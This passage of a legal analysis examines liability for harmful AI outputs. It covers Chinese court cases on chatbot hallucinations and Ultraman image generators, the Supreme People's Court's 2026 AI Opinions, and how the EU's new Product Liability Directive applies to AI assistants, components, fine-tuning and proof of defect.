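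Producing the content cannot fully explain the different outcomes, because the Hangzhou company's model also composed its own falsehood. A Workers' Daily commentary, reprinted in Securities Times as *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？*, attributes the outcomes to how much control each provider had and how deeply it processed the information. These factors do not distinguish the cases well either. The Hangzhou company had built its model and ran the service, so it had at least as much control as Baidu.

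The kind of harm is a better explanation. Baidu damaged Li's reputation, which Chinese law protects directly, while the Hangzhou user claimed only economic losses. The Hangzhou court had said this difference matters. It also explains the remedies, because a court can order an apology for damage to reputation even if the victim has lost no money, but it has nothing to remedy when a user claims economic losses and has suffered none.

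Li was also, in effect, an outsider. He found the answer by searching for information about himself, but the harm came from what other people might read. Unlike the Hangzhou user, who checked the university's website before relying on the chatbot, Li had no way to make strangers check what they read about him, and the warnings that protected the Hangzhou company would have done little for him.

The falsehood also counted against Baidu because it was about a crime. Xu Minchuan, a law professor at Southeast University, argues that a company offering answers to the public should expect problems with criminal records and private information, and should have filters, fact-checking and fast correction in place for them. On this view, Baidu had to foresee false claims about crimes in general, but not the particular explosion that was invented. This is a sensible reply to Baidu's defence, since companies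 can treat questions about named people and crimes differently from questions about restaurants.

Notice seems to have played a limited role in the court's reasoning. The court held Baidu liable for generating and publishing the falsehood, not for ignoring Li's complaints, and took Baidu's later correction into account when choosing the remedy. But because Baidu had received complaints, the case is weak authority for holding a provider liable before anyone complains. *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, describes a case in which an AI search platform displayed links to pirated television programmes. The platform escaped liability because it acted promptly and had no intent to infringe. Unlike Baidu, however, it had linked to other people's material rather than inventing a falsehood.

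Li's remedy was modest, because a letter to him does not correct the beliefs of people who read the answer. In *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, Xu Wei (2025) argues that apologies do not suit generative AI and that the provider should instead send a correction to the users who saw the false content, or publish one on a dedicated page. A correction would have helped Li more, provided it did not spread the accusation to people who had never seen it.

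### The two Ultraman cases

Chinese courts had already considered AI providers' fault in two copyright disputes over Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. A Shanghai company that held rights to the character in China brought both cases.

The Guangzhou Internet Court decided the first case on 8 February 2024. The defendant ran a website with a chatbot and an image generator, and users who typed "Ultraman" could get pictures of him (Ma, Xu and Wu, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*). The court held that the operator had itself infringed copyright, including the right of reproduction (Linklaters, *China: First AI output copyright infringement case*). The court found the operator careless because the site had no complaints channel, did not warn users about infringement and did not label its images as AI-generated. It awarded 10,000 yuan of the 300,000 claimed and ordered the operator to stop the infringing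 images, for example by filtering keywords.

The Hangzhou Internet Court decided the second case later in 2024, and an appeal court upheld the ruling that December. Users had uploaded Ultraman pictures to a platform, trained small add-on models on them, and shared those models so that others could generate similar images. The court held the platform liable for contributing to its users' infringement and awarded 30,000 yuan. The platform did not choose the pictures, but it should have known what its users were doing, because Ultraman is famous and the add-on models reproduced him reliably. Liang adds that the courts consider whether a platform profits and has reasonable controls, such as filters and a complaints procedure.

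The Guangzhou operator was liable for images that its own service produced. The Hangzhou platform was liable for tolerating what its users did, but had to pay three times as much. The sums are a poor guide to relative blame, since courts set such awards at their discretion when nobody can prove the claimant's loss or the defendant's profit. More important for later cases, the Hangzhou platform could not escape liability by showing that it lacked actual knowledge. Under the "should have known" standard, a provider can be at fault before it receives a complaint.

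### The Supreme People's Court's 2026 opinions

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (Opinions on Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence), which contains 24 articles of guidance. The Opinions are a policy document, not legislation or a formal judicial interpretation, but Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, expects them to carry considerable authority in practice.

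Article 3 of the Opinions makes fault-based liability the national default, as in the Hangzhou case, so a claimant must prove fault unless a statute clearly provides otherwise. Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026), by the law professor Sun Haoliang, notes that physical AI products such as self-driving cars remain under product liability. When judging fault, courts should consider the setting in which people use the AI, how autonomous and transparent it is, the potential risks, and how many people they could affect. Courts should also consider what the developer and provider did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. That last factor could help claimants, because a company that merely matched its competitors may have to explain why it did not use a better available safeguard.

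Article 7 deals with false accusations more directly. If a model automatically generates content that violates someone's reputation, privacy or similar personal rights, the victim can notify the provider. The notice must include preliminary evidence and the victim's real identity. A provider that then fails to act promptly, for instance by stopping the model from generating the content, is liable for the resulting damage. At the launch, Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, justified the rule by saying that providers cannot predict what users will type or check so many answers in advance, but can and should act once a victim notifies them (Zhong, 2026, *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？*).

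Baidu would probably have lost under Article 7 too, if Li's letter contained the required evidence. But a provider that corrected the answer at once would have a much better defence than the Nanjing court's reasoning suggests. That court spoke of a higher duty to review generated content, whereas Zhou considered it unrealistic to review every answer before it appears. Courts could reconcile these views by requiring general precautions for dangerous subjects, such as criminal records, but not a check of each answer.

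The Supreme People's Court has also left open liability without notice. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) reports that the court's adjudication committee would not rule out applying Article 1197 of the Civil Code when a provider ignores an obvious likelihood of infringement. That article makes an online service jointly liable if it knew or should have known that a user was infringing someone's rights and did nothing. It fits the Hangzhou Ultraman case exactly, but fits a hallucination less well because no user has done anything wrong.

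Users can be liable themselves. Under Article 7, a person who maliciously prompts a model into producing infringing content is liable for the harm, and the provider may share liability if it ignores a notice. A user who carelessly publishes a hallucination may also be liable. Securities Times describes a case in which a blogger posted an AI-written article that presented an unrelated business as a major subsidiary of a well-known company. The blogger knew the text came from an AI and might be wrong, but did not check it or label it prominently. A district court in Hangzhou ordered a corrective statement and 30,000 yuan in compensation.

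Two procedural rules also help victims. Article 8 lets courts order someone, before a full trial, to stop violating personal rights if delay would cause harm that is hard to repair. Cheng Zijiao (2026) explains in *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* that if a company refuses without good reason to produce records it holds, a court may accept the other side's claim that the records would hurt the company's case. The second rule matters a great deal when liability depends on fault, because the evidence of what a provider tested and knew is usually in its own files.

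The first person injured by a wrong answer cannot rely on notice, because they could not have complained about the answer beforehand. The man who took the wrong dose and the taxpayer would therefore both have to rely on Article 3 and prove fault. For both of them, the Hangzhou court's three duties remain the most detailed guide to what a Chinese court would expect of the provider.

### Chinese rules for developers that only supply a model

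Baidu and the company in the Hangzhou hallucination case both ran their own services. The Guangzhou Ultraman case is more informative about the supply chain, because the website operator had obtained its image generator from another company through a programming interface. The court still held the operator liable, but refused to order it to remove Ultraman from the training data because it had not trained the model. The claimant could stop that website from producing the images, but the model was not changed.

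Article 7 of the Opinions places the duty to act on the provider of the service, a term that may include some suppliers. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI defines a provider broadly enough to cover a company that offers its service through a programming interface. If judges read Article 7 the same way, a victim could send a notice to both the developer that hosts the model and the deployer whose assistant produced the accusation. A developer that has released its model for download would be harder to bring within the definition.

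The Opinions tell courts to distinguish general from specialised models and open from closed ones, according to how the technology works, how far its risks spread and how much control each company has, but do not fix the shares of responsibility. People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) reports that courts may exempt an open-source software developer that supplies code modules for free and openly describes their functions and security risks. This rule is in the intellectual property provisions and refers to code, so it is doubtful whether it would protect the developer of a downloadable model against a defamation claim.

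Control over the model could also determine what each company must do after a complaint. Xiong Qi, in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, argues that when a particular prompt reliably reproduces infringing content, the necessary measures may include changing the model's parameters. Usually only the developer can do that. Xiong is writing about copyright, and a model may not repeat an invented accusation as reliably as it reproduces a famous character. If it does, the same argument would support a duty on the developer to act after notice, much like the duty German law might impose on an indirect disturber.

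## Which AI harms the EU Product Liability Directive covers

The Hangzhou Internet Court refused to apply strict product liability to a chatbot because it regarded the chatbot as a service. By contrast, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that first reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. Before looking for a defect, a court has to decide whether a wrong answer comes from a product, whether the directive covers that kind of harm, and which companies are liable for it.

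### Software, services and AI

Under Article 4 of the Directive, a product is any movable item, including software. The recitals, introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law, list AI systems as an example of software. Under recital 13, software is a product whether it is stored on the user's device, runs in the cloud or is supplied as a service. The company that develops the software is its manufacturer, and so is the provider of an AI system, as the AI Act defines "provider". A free assistant is also a product if the company offers it in the course of business.

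Recital 13 of the Directive refers to AI systems, which the AI Act distinguishes from the models inside them. A developer that supplies only a model might therefore argue that it has made a file of numbers and not a product. This argument looks weak, because the recital says software can cause damage "through its execution", and a model produces answers only when a computer runs it.

The Directive does not cover services as such, so courts will have to distinguish software that a customer uses from a service that somebody performs with software. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) compares this to the difference between buying a car and taking a taxi. The institute, an independent body whose earlier drafts influenced the Directive, would ask who chose the software for the task, who decided when to run it, who typed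 in the input and who is first to check the output. Someone who asks a chatbot a question does all of this, so the chatbot is a product. A tax adviser who drafts a client's letter with generative AI is providing a service, so the client has no product claim against the adviser.

AI search summaries are harder to classify. The user types the query, but Google decides whether an AI overview appears. If a court called the overview a service, the claimant could cite *Veedfald* (2001). In that case, the EU Court of Justice applied the old directive to a defective fluid that a hospital had made for use in another hospital run by the same authority. By analogy, a company that builds software for its own service could be liable as the software's manufacturer. The European Law Institute considers this possible but warns that the Court might reject the analogy when the software and the service are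 closely interwoven. Its whole analysis is tentative because the Court has not yet interpreted the new Directive on any of these points.

### The horseradish recipe in KRONE

AI developers are most likely to quote another sentence from Recital 13: "Information is not, however, to be considered a product". The product liability rules therefore do not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books and media files.

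The EU Court of Justice drew a similar line under the old directive, in a case about a newspaper. On 31 December 2016, a regional edition of Austria's *Kronen-Zeitung* printed a column by a member of a religious order, who recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. One reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours, until a toxic skin reaction caused her severe pain. She sued the publisher, lost twice, and appealed to Austria's Supreme Court, which asked the EU court whether the newspaper was a defective product.

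In its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a newspaper containing inaccurate health advice was not a defective product. A defect has to lie in the product's inherent characteristics, such as its presentation or use. The health advice was a service, and the newspaper was only the medium that carried it. Because the old directive did not cover services, neither the publisher, the printer nor the author was strictly liable. The reader could still sue on other grounds, such as fault.

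### Whether a wrong dose is mere information

The man in the running example who took the wrong dose is in much the same position as the reader with the horseradish. Each followed a false health instruction and was injured by something other than the instruction itself, a drug in his case and a plant in hers.

A developer would rely on that similarity. The court in *KRONE* expressly excluded inaccurate advice that "concerns the use of another physical item", and a drug is such an item. Nobody would be strictly liable if an e-book gave the same wrong dose, and it may seem odd for the answer to change because a model wrote the sentence. The developer could also point to recital 16, where lawmakers did include one kind of file, the design file that controls a machine such as a 3D printer. A faulty design file makes the printer produce a dangerous object without anyone believing what the file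 says, whereas a dose on a screen does no harm until a person decides to follow it.

The injured man would rely on the court's reason for its ruling, which was that the fault did not lie in the newspaper's own characteristics. He would argue that an assistant that invents a dose does have a fault in its own characteristics, because it is made to compose answers. He could add that recital 17 treats the traffic data in a navigation system as a component of the product, although traffic data is information and the driver decides where to turn. He could also cite recital 32, under which a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour.

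The European Law Institute distinguishes information that a system merely displays from information that it generates, and illustrates the difference with three versions of the horseradish recipe. In the first, a social media platform shows a user's old post, in which the user typed "hours" instead of "minutes". The platform has the same protection as a newspaper. In the second, the platform's AI writes a recipe from several sources and gives the application time as eight hours. The AI's own function has caused the injury, so the platform is liable as the manufacturer of a defective system. In the third, the AI only selects an existing post, but because of faulty training it picks the one with the wrong time over several correct ones. The institute would treat that as a product failure too.

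This is a sensible way to apply *KRONE* to a dose that the model made up. It is less clear how to treat a wrong dose that an assistant finds on a website and accurately rewords. The institute would probably still call the answer generated information. A developer could reply, as the newspaper did, that the information was already wrong before its product repeated it. German courts face a similar choice over AI overviews in personality-rights cases.

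Scholars had doubts about this boundary before the Directive passed. The case note *Product Liability for Information products?* says that *KRONE* reached the right result but that some of the court's arguments were unsound. US judges have asked only whether a book is legible, not whether it is accurate. *Unsettled Law* (2024) questions whether that approach suits generative AI, because a model interacts with its users and can tailor its answers to each of them. Personalisation is a good reason to expect more care from a chatbot than from a book, but it does not show that the chatbot is a product, since doctors also tailor their advice and they provide a service. The injured man has a stronger argument in the fact that the developer built the chatbot and released it to the public.

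The Directive's structure also allows a court to read the exclusion of information narrowly. The exclusion appears only in a recital, which has no binding force of its own, while the binding definition of "product" in Article 4 includes software without any such exception.

### The harms on the list

The European Parliament and Council limited compensation to three types of damage, which Article 6 sets out:

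- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, apart from the defective product itself and property that the owner uses exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data, unless the owner uses the data for professional purposes.

If the damage is on this list, the victim can recover all resulting material losses, such as medical expenses and lost income. National law decides whether the victim also receives compensation for pain and suffering. Wagner (2024) notes in *Next Generation EU Product Liability* that the new Directive also drops the 1985 Directive's €500 deduction from property damage claims and no longer lets member states cap a manufacturer's total liability.

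Under recital 21, the directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically certified, affects the victim's general state of health and is serious enough that it could require treatment. Milder anxiety does not count. Bloomberg Law's *EU’s New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* gives the example of a chatbot that induces a user to harm himself. The European Law Institute gives a similar example, in which a companion chatbot tells a lonely user that suicide would solve his problems, and considers that chatbot clearly a product.

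The directive covers property that self-employed people use both privately and for work, but not data they use for work. If an AI model writes faulty firmware that ruins a freelance designer's laptop, she can claim for the laptop as long as she also uses it privately. If an AI agent deletes her files, she can claim only for those she does not use for work. Even for private files, she must have suffered a real loss, and recital 20 rules out compensation if she can restore them from a backup at no cost.

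Under Recital 24, harms such as pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The recital does not mention reputational harm, but that is excluded too, because it is not in Article 6's exhaustive list of compensable damage. Only natural persons can claim, so the publishers who sued Google in Munich could not have used the directive even if a false overview had caused them to lose data. Wagner sees no good reason to protect consumers but not businesses, and notes that national tort law will have to fill the gap, as it did under the old directive.

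### The fraudster, the patient and the taxpayer

The man whom the assistant called a fraudster has no claim for the damage to his reputation, because that type of harm is not on the Directive's list. It doesn't matter that he never used the service, since the Directive protects anyone whom a defective product injures, including bystanders. If the accusation made him clinically depressed, that harm would be on the list, and the words "by themselves" in recital 24 leave room for such a claim. He could then recover the cost of therapy and the income he lost through illness, but not the income he lost because customers stopped trusting him. A court might still hesitate to accept that a false sentence about a person makes software unsafe, because safety in product liability has mostly concerned physical danger.

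The man who took the wrong dose suffered the kind of harm that the Directive most clearly covers, but recital 13 could block his claim. If it doesn't, he can claim his medical costs and lost earnings, and an insurer that has paid his hospital bill may be able to take over that part of the claim. In some countries his family may also claim, because recital 27 lets national law extend the right to people who suffer as a result of his injury.

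The taxpayer has no claim under the Directive, however bad the advice, because her loss is purely economic. The European Law Institute gives losses from flawed investment software as an example of what the Directive excludes. She would have a claim only if the assistant did something other than advise her, such as corrupting her private tax records while filling in the return. She could then claim the cost of restoring the records, but not the penalty for the mistaken return.

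### The companies that an injured user can sue

Strict liability falls mainly on the manufacturer, which the Directive defines broadly to include a company that develops a product, has another firm develop it, or puts its own name or trade mark on somebody else's product. A pharmacy chain that offers a supplier's health assistant under its own brand is therefore a manufacturer, even though it wrote none of the software. Such a deployer could defend itself against a negligence claim by showing that it had chosen and tested the assistant carefully, but this is not a defence to strict liability.

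The model's developer may also be liable if its branding appears on the product. Under recital 36, a person can present itself as the manufacturer by authorising someone else to use its name. If the pharmacy's assistant carries the model's brand with the developer's permission, the injured man could argue that the developer has done this. A small "powered by" notice would be weaker evidence than a shared brand name, since users may think it identifies only a component.

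If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as many AI developers are, the man can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. An importer may be hard to identify when a user in Lyon connects directly to a server in California. The representative is a more promising defendant, because the AI Act requires most non-EU developers of general-purpose models to appoint one in the EU. That appointee seems to meet the Directive's definition of an authorised representative, which is someone with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer.

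Distributors are liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be found and they fail to name one, or their own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. The same rule applies to online platforms, possibly including app stores, if they present a product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the platform itself, or a trader under its control, was supplying it.

Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, so the man can demand the full sum from any of them. Under Article 15, none of them can limit its liability to him through its terms of service, even if he accepted them.

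### A general-purpose model as a component

When one company builds an assistant on another company's model, someone harmed by the assistant can sue the model's developer as the maker of a component. A component is any tangible or intangible item, or any "related service", that is part of a product or connected to it. A related service is a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. A model downloaded and built into the app is an intangible item, and a model the app reaches over the internet is a related service because the assistant could not answer without it.

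A developer in the second position would have a weak argument that it falls outside Article 8 because it provides a service and manufactures nothing. Article 8 makes the "manufacturer" of a defective component liable and does not mention service providers, but the definition of a component includes related services, and software remains a product when a company supplies it online.

The app's manufacturer can be liable for the model only if it had control over the integration. This is easy to show if the manufacturer connected the model itself or agreed to the connection. Making the connection technically possible does not by itself count as consent. If an app lets users plug in any model and a user chooses one that gives dangerous answers, the app's manufacturer may escape liability for the model. Recital 36 still allows a claim against the model's developer if the model is a product in its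 own right.

The claimant also has to show that the model itself was defective and made the finished assistant defective. If the model handled doses well until the application developer connected it to an outdated list of medicines, the model's developer is not liable. If the model invented the dose, its developer may be liable even though it had no contract or other dealings with the man and did not know the app existed. Liability here extends much further than it does under the UKJT's view of English negligence law. Instead of arguing that it owed the man no duty, the developer would have to argue that a general model is not defective just because it performs badly at a specialised task for which somebody else chose it.

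Wagner explains the policy behind this as "liability follows control". As machines become more automated, decisions shift from their users to the companies that design them, so the cost of accidents should shift to those companies too. For general-purpose AI, the principle doesn't identify a single liable company, because the model's developer controls how the model behaves while the application developer controls what people use it for. Under joint liability, the injured man doesn't have to work out which of them had more control.

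### What fine-tuning changes

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. If product safety rules define "substantial", that definition applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

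Ordinary fine-tuning will often not count as a substantial modification under this test. Training a general model to write in the style of a company's customer service team creates no new danger, but removing the model's refusals to discuss overdoses clearly increases the risk. Fine-tuning for medical advice is harder to judge, because a general-purpose model was already meant for almost any use. If the developer's risk assessment discussed medical uses, the developer foresaw the change, and it may not count as substantial. A thorough assessment could therefore make it harder for the developer to pass responsibility to the company that did the fine-tuning.

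Under the Directive, a product is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises its modification or can still supply updates. A developer that lets customers fine-tune a model on the developer's own servers meets both conditions, and would remain liable for a defect introduced by the fine-tuning. A developer that has released its model for download can no longer force an update, but its licence probably permits modification, and a claimant could call that authorisation. The developer could cite Recital 18, under which merely providing the technical possibility of integration is not consent. This is only a partial defence, because the recital concerns the integration of components rather than changes to the product itself, and a licence that expressly allows changes goes beyond a technical possibility.

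This test may make little difference to a company that fine-tunes a model and sells an app under its own name, because it is already the app's manufacturer. The test matters more when a company fine-tunes a model and passes it on for others to build with. Such a company can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not affect, but this will be hard because fine-tuning can change numbers throughout a model.

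### Open-source models

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If a university group publishes a model for anyone to use, change and redistribute, and a company later builds a dangerous product on it, an injured person cannot sue the university under the Directive. The company is liable for defects in the model as well as in its own work.

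It is doubtful whether the exception protects a commercial developer that gives away a model for download. Recital 14 describes software whose source code is openly shared and which users may freely run, modify and redistribute. A developer that publishes only the trained model, under a licence that forbids certain uses, may not meet that description. Even if it does, the release must also be outside a commercial activity. Software supplied for a price is commercial, and so is software supplied in return for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. A free model that attracts customers to the developer's paid services is harder to classify. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small Austrian software businesses, suspects, with some doubt, that the business context will matter more than the lack of a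 price. The Directive's definition of supply supports that view because it includes free products if the activity is commercial.

### Recourse between the companies

A company that has compensated the victim can seek repayment under national law from the others that were liable. The Directive lets a company that builds a software component into its product agree in advance not to seek repayment from the component's maker, if that maker was a small enterprise when it supplied the component. This rule is meant to encourage small software firms to innovate. A start-up with a handful of staff could use it, but the leading model developers are far too big.

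It is unclear whether a large developer can obtain the same promise from its customers. Lawmakers might have mentioned small firms because they wanted only small firms to have this protection. But Article 15 prohibits exclusions only "in relation to the injured person", and recourse otherwise depends on national law, which may leave businesses free to divide the loss between themselves. If large developers can obtain the promise, a European application developer could have to pay for the model's mistakes, much as an English deployer might. The injured man would be affected only if the application developer had no money, and he could then still sue the model's developer directly.

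Component makers without such a contract face new costs. In January, Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat (2026), drew attention to the financial burden on manufacturers, especially component makers.

### Models released before December 2026

The old directive continues to apply to products that reached the EU market before 9 December 2026, and lawyers disputed for years whether it covered software at all. A person injured by an older assistant may therefore face an argument that the new Directive has settled for newer ones. (Read literally, a product released on 9 December itself falls under neither, because the new rules apply "after" that date and the old ones to products released "before" it. Austria's draft law closes the gap by covering products released after 8 December.)

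Under recital 40, a product counts as newly supplied on the date an update substantially modifies it. The same applies if an AI system changes substantially through continuous learning. This is the same test that applies to fine-tuning. An assistant released under the old law would stay under it after a correction to the way it formats answers, but would probably come under the new law after an update that lets it read medical records and recommend treatment.

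A common case in between is a company that launched an assistant in 2024 and replaces the model behind it in 2027 without changing the name. The company could argue that this is the same assistant with better performance, that it had anticipated the improvement in its risk assessment, and that the risk has gone down. The injured man would answer that the new model is a separate piece of software that nobody could use in the EU before 2027. His argument is more natural if the developer also markets the model separately, with its own name and documentation. For a minor update, he could try arguing that the update itself was the defective component, since recital 18 lists updates among components. No court has ruled on either argument.

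The two laws could also apply to the same injury. If a health app launched in 2027 uses a model from early 2026, the app is a new product and its maker is liable under the new Directive, including for the model. The model's developer could argue that its own product reached the market earlier, so only the old law applies to it.

A victim generally loses the right to compensation ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Only a substantial modification, not a smaller update, starts a new period.

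### National laws in Germany and Austria

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into their own law. With a few exceptions, they may not make its rules stricter or more lenient, so they differ mainly in whether they met the deadline.

In Germany, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) proposed the first comprehensive reform of product liability since 1989. The Bundestag passed the law on 8 October 2026, and it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. The law does not seem to settle whether chatbot answers are products. In slides on the government's bill, the medical technology association BVMed (2026) listed AI systems as products but not the mere content of digital files. The Directive makes the same distinction.

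Austria, where the horseradish case began, was late in implementing the Directive. Its justice ministry sent a draft Product Liability Act to parliament on 23 October and took comments until 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not introduced a bill. The delay could matter to an Austrian victim because an individual cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until parliament acts, an Austrian court would have to apply the existing 1988 law and interpret it in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows. That law uses the old definition of a product, which mentions electricity but not software. If the court could not interpret the definition to include an AI assistant, the victim might have to seek compensation from the Austrian state for missing the deadline.

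## Proving defect and causation

Even if a court accepts that an AI assistant is a product, the man who took the wrong dose must still prove damage, defect and causation under Article 10(1) of the Product Liability Directive. Medical records will usually prove the damage. Defect and causation are harder to prove because a language model can give a dangerous answer to a question it has answered correctly for someone else.

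### What makes a model defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. The test concerns only safety, so an assistant that merely writes dull letters is not defective. Courts apply the test objectively, asking what the public at large may expect given how the company presents the product, how people will foreseeably use it and any special needs of the intended users, such as children. People foreseeably ask general assistants about medicines, so a clause in the terms of use telling them not to would do little to protect the developer.

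Warnings count for less in the EU than they did in the Hangzhou hallucination case. In recital 31, the European Parliament and Council said that a manufacturer cannot make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong. But a warning is still part of the product's presentation, so a specific warning beside the dose could lower the level of safety the public is entitled to expect.

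Models vary their answers by design. Most choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, also cite research in which redundant wording in a question made the answers significantly worse. A single wrong dose differs from one cracked bottle in a batch because the users who got the right dose were using the same model. It therefore makes more sense to locate the defect in the model's tendency to give dangerous answers and to treat the man's answer as evidence of it. A model that gets a common dose wrong once in 20 attempts is much easier to call defective than one that does so once in a million.

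Under the European Law Institute's reading of Article 7, the claimant does not have to examine the code or show how the company could have written it better, because a court can look at how the software behaves. But the institute warns that errors are a constant and largely unavoidable feature of software, so an injury does not by itself prove a defect.

Recital 30 may help later claimants. It allows a court to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, a rule that comes from a 2015 case about pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. People who use the same version of a model are in a similar position to patients with devices from the same series. But the recital is aimed at especially dangerous products, and the rule would not prove that the model's flaw caused the next user's injury.

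### The benchmark for a safe answer

The Directive does not require perfection, and an assistant that answers thousands of different medical questions cannot avoid every error. The public may still be entitled to expect near-perfection on a few points, such as never encouraging suicide, because an assistant can always decline to do so.

Average error rates can mislead a court that compares an AI assistant with a human expert. The comparison is particularly tempting if the company advertises the assistant as a substitute for a pharmacist, but the assistant might make fewer mistakes than pharmacists overall and still recommend a tenfold overdose that no pharmacist would. A pharmacist is also not always the realistic alternative, because many users would have searched the web if they had not asked the assistant.

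A claimant might point to a safer rival model. Under Article 7(3), a court cannot find a defect solely because a better product exists, but it can treat that product as part of the evidence. If most rival models check doses against a medicines database and the defendant's does not, a court may conclude that the public can expect the check. Showing that rival models are equally bad would help the developer less than it would in Hangzhou, because the test depends on what the public may expect, not on what the industry does.

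The remaining benchmark is the state of safety practice. A court could ask which safeguards were available, what they would have cost and how many injuries they would have prevented. The European Law Institute reports a long dispute over whether the Directive permits this kind of weighing, which only the EU Court of Justice can settle. Safety practice is probably the most practical benchmark for a general-purpose model, since it lets a court separate tolerable errors from intolerable ones. But it would reintroduce a negligence standard if a developer could escape liability merely by taking the usual precautions. Courts can avoid this by treating safety practice as evidence of what is achievable, without accepting compliance as a defence.

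### Access to the company's evidence

Article 9 lets the injured man ask the court to order disclosure once he has presented enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. A saved copy of the conversation, the leaflet with the correct dose and a doctor's report should be enough.

The defendant must then hand over the relevant evidence it has. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) suggests that this evidence could include design documents, source code, training and validation data, and test reports. In a case about a wrong dose, the conversation log would be especially useful if it recorded the model's version, settings and standing instructions, and any documents the model looked up. Pre-release evaluations could show how often the model got doses wrong, and incident reports could show when the company learned of similar errors.

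Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate. Companies will often object that the material is a trade secret, but *The New Product Liability* (A&O Shearman, 2024) explains that this does not automatically end the duty to disclose. The court can restrict who sees the documents or attends the hearing. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. Recital 42 extends disclosure to documents the company must create by compiling existing material, so a judge could ask for a table of dosing errors instead of a million transcripts, though probably not for new tests. The defendant can also seek evidence, including the rest of the man's chat history.

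These disclosure rules bind only the parties to the case, and Recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant on another company's model. The chain may have the logs, while the model's developer has the evaluations. A claimant who sues only the chain may never see the evaluations, so he has good reason to sue both. If the developer released the model for download, it may have no record of the claimant's conversation with the assistant.

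### When a court presumes a defect

If the defendant does not disclose evidence as ordered, the court must presume that the product was defective. This presumption is much less useful if the defendant routinely deleted its logs before anyone sued, because Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. But if the law required the product to record its own operation, Recital 46 treats a missing logging function as a breach of a safety requirement, which leads to the same presumption.

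A court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recital's example is a glass bottle that explodes. The European Law Institute points out that recognizing an obvious malfunction requires some prior idea of what the product should never do. An answer recommending a hundred times the normal dose of a drug might qualify, but one recommending 20% too much probably would not, since only someone who knows the drug would notice.

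In less obvious cases, Article 10(4) applies. If the claimant still faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect after disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, he need only show that a defect is likely. Recital 48 lists machine learning as an example of such complexity and does not require him to explain how the system works. He may not be able to show excessive difficulty if the same version is still online, because his expert could ask it the same question a thousand times and count the errors.

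The claimant must show that a defect is likely before the presumption applies, and the defendant can then rebut it. Freshfields therefore overstates the presumption's effect by calling it a de facto reversal of the burden of proof. How much it helps the claimant depends on the country. German judges normally have to be convinced of a fact, so requiring the claimant to show only that a defect is likely would be a large concession. Irish judges ask only whether a fact is more likely than not, so the presumption may add very little.

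### AI Act duties as safety requirements

A breach of the AI Act could also lead a court to presume a defect. Under Article 10(2)(b) of the EU Product Liability Directive, the claimant must show that the product does not comply with a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the risk of the damage they suffered.

The Act contains no obvious requirement that a general assistant could breach. According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), the law directly requires only high-risk systems to be accurate. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* reports that EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules by a year, to August 2028, for AI in products covered by existing safety legislation.

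All developers of general-purpose models have some duties under Article 53, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces. They must give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The duty to inform other companies is more relevant to an overdose than the copyright policy, since a pharmacy chain that knew its model was unreliable on doses might have added a check. But that duty concerns documentation, and a model can be safe even if its documentation is poor.

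*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) notes that developers of the most capable models must also assess and mitigate systemic risks under Article 55. Freshfields distinguish rules about the product itself, such as cybersecurity, from rules about the company's procedures, such as risk management and documentation. They doubt that a breach of the procedural rules makes a product defective, yet they later give a missing risk management system as an example of a breach that could trigger the presumption. Their earlier view better fits the wording of Article 10(2)(b), which requires the product itself to be non-compliant.

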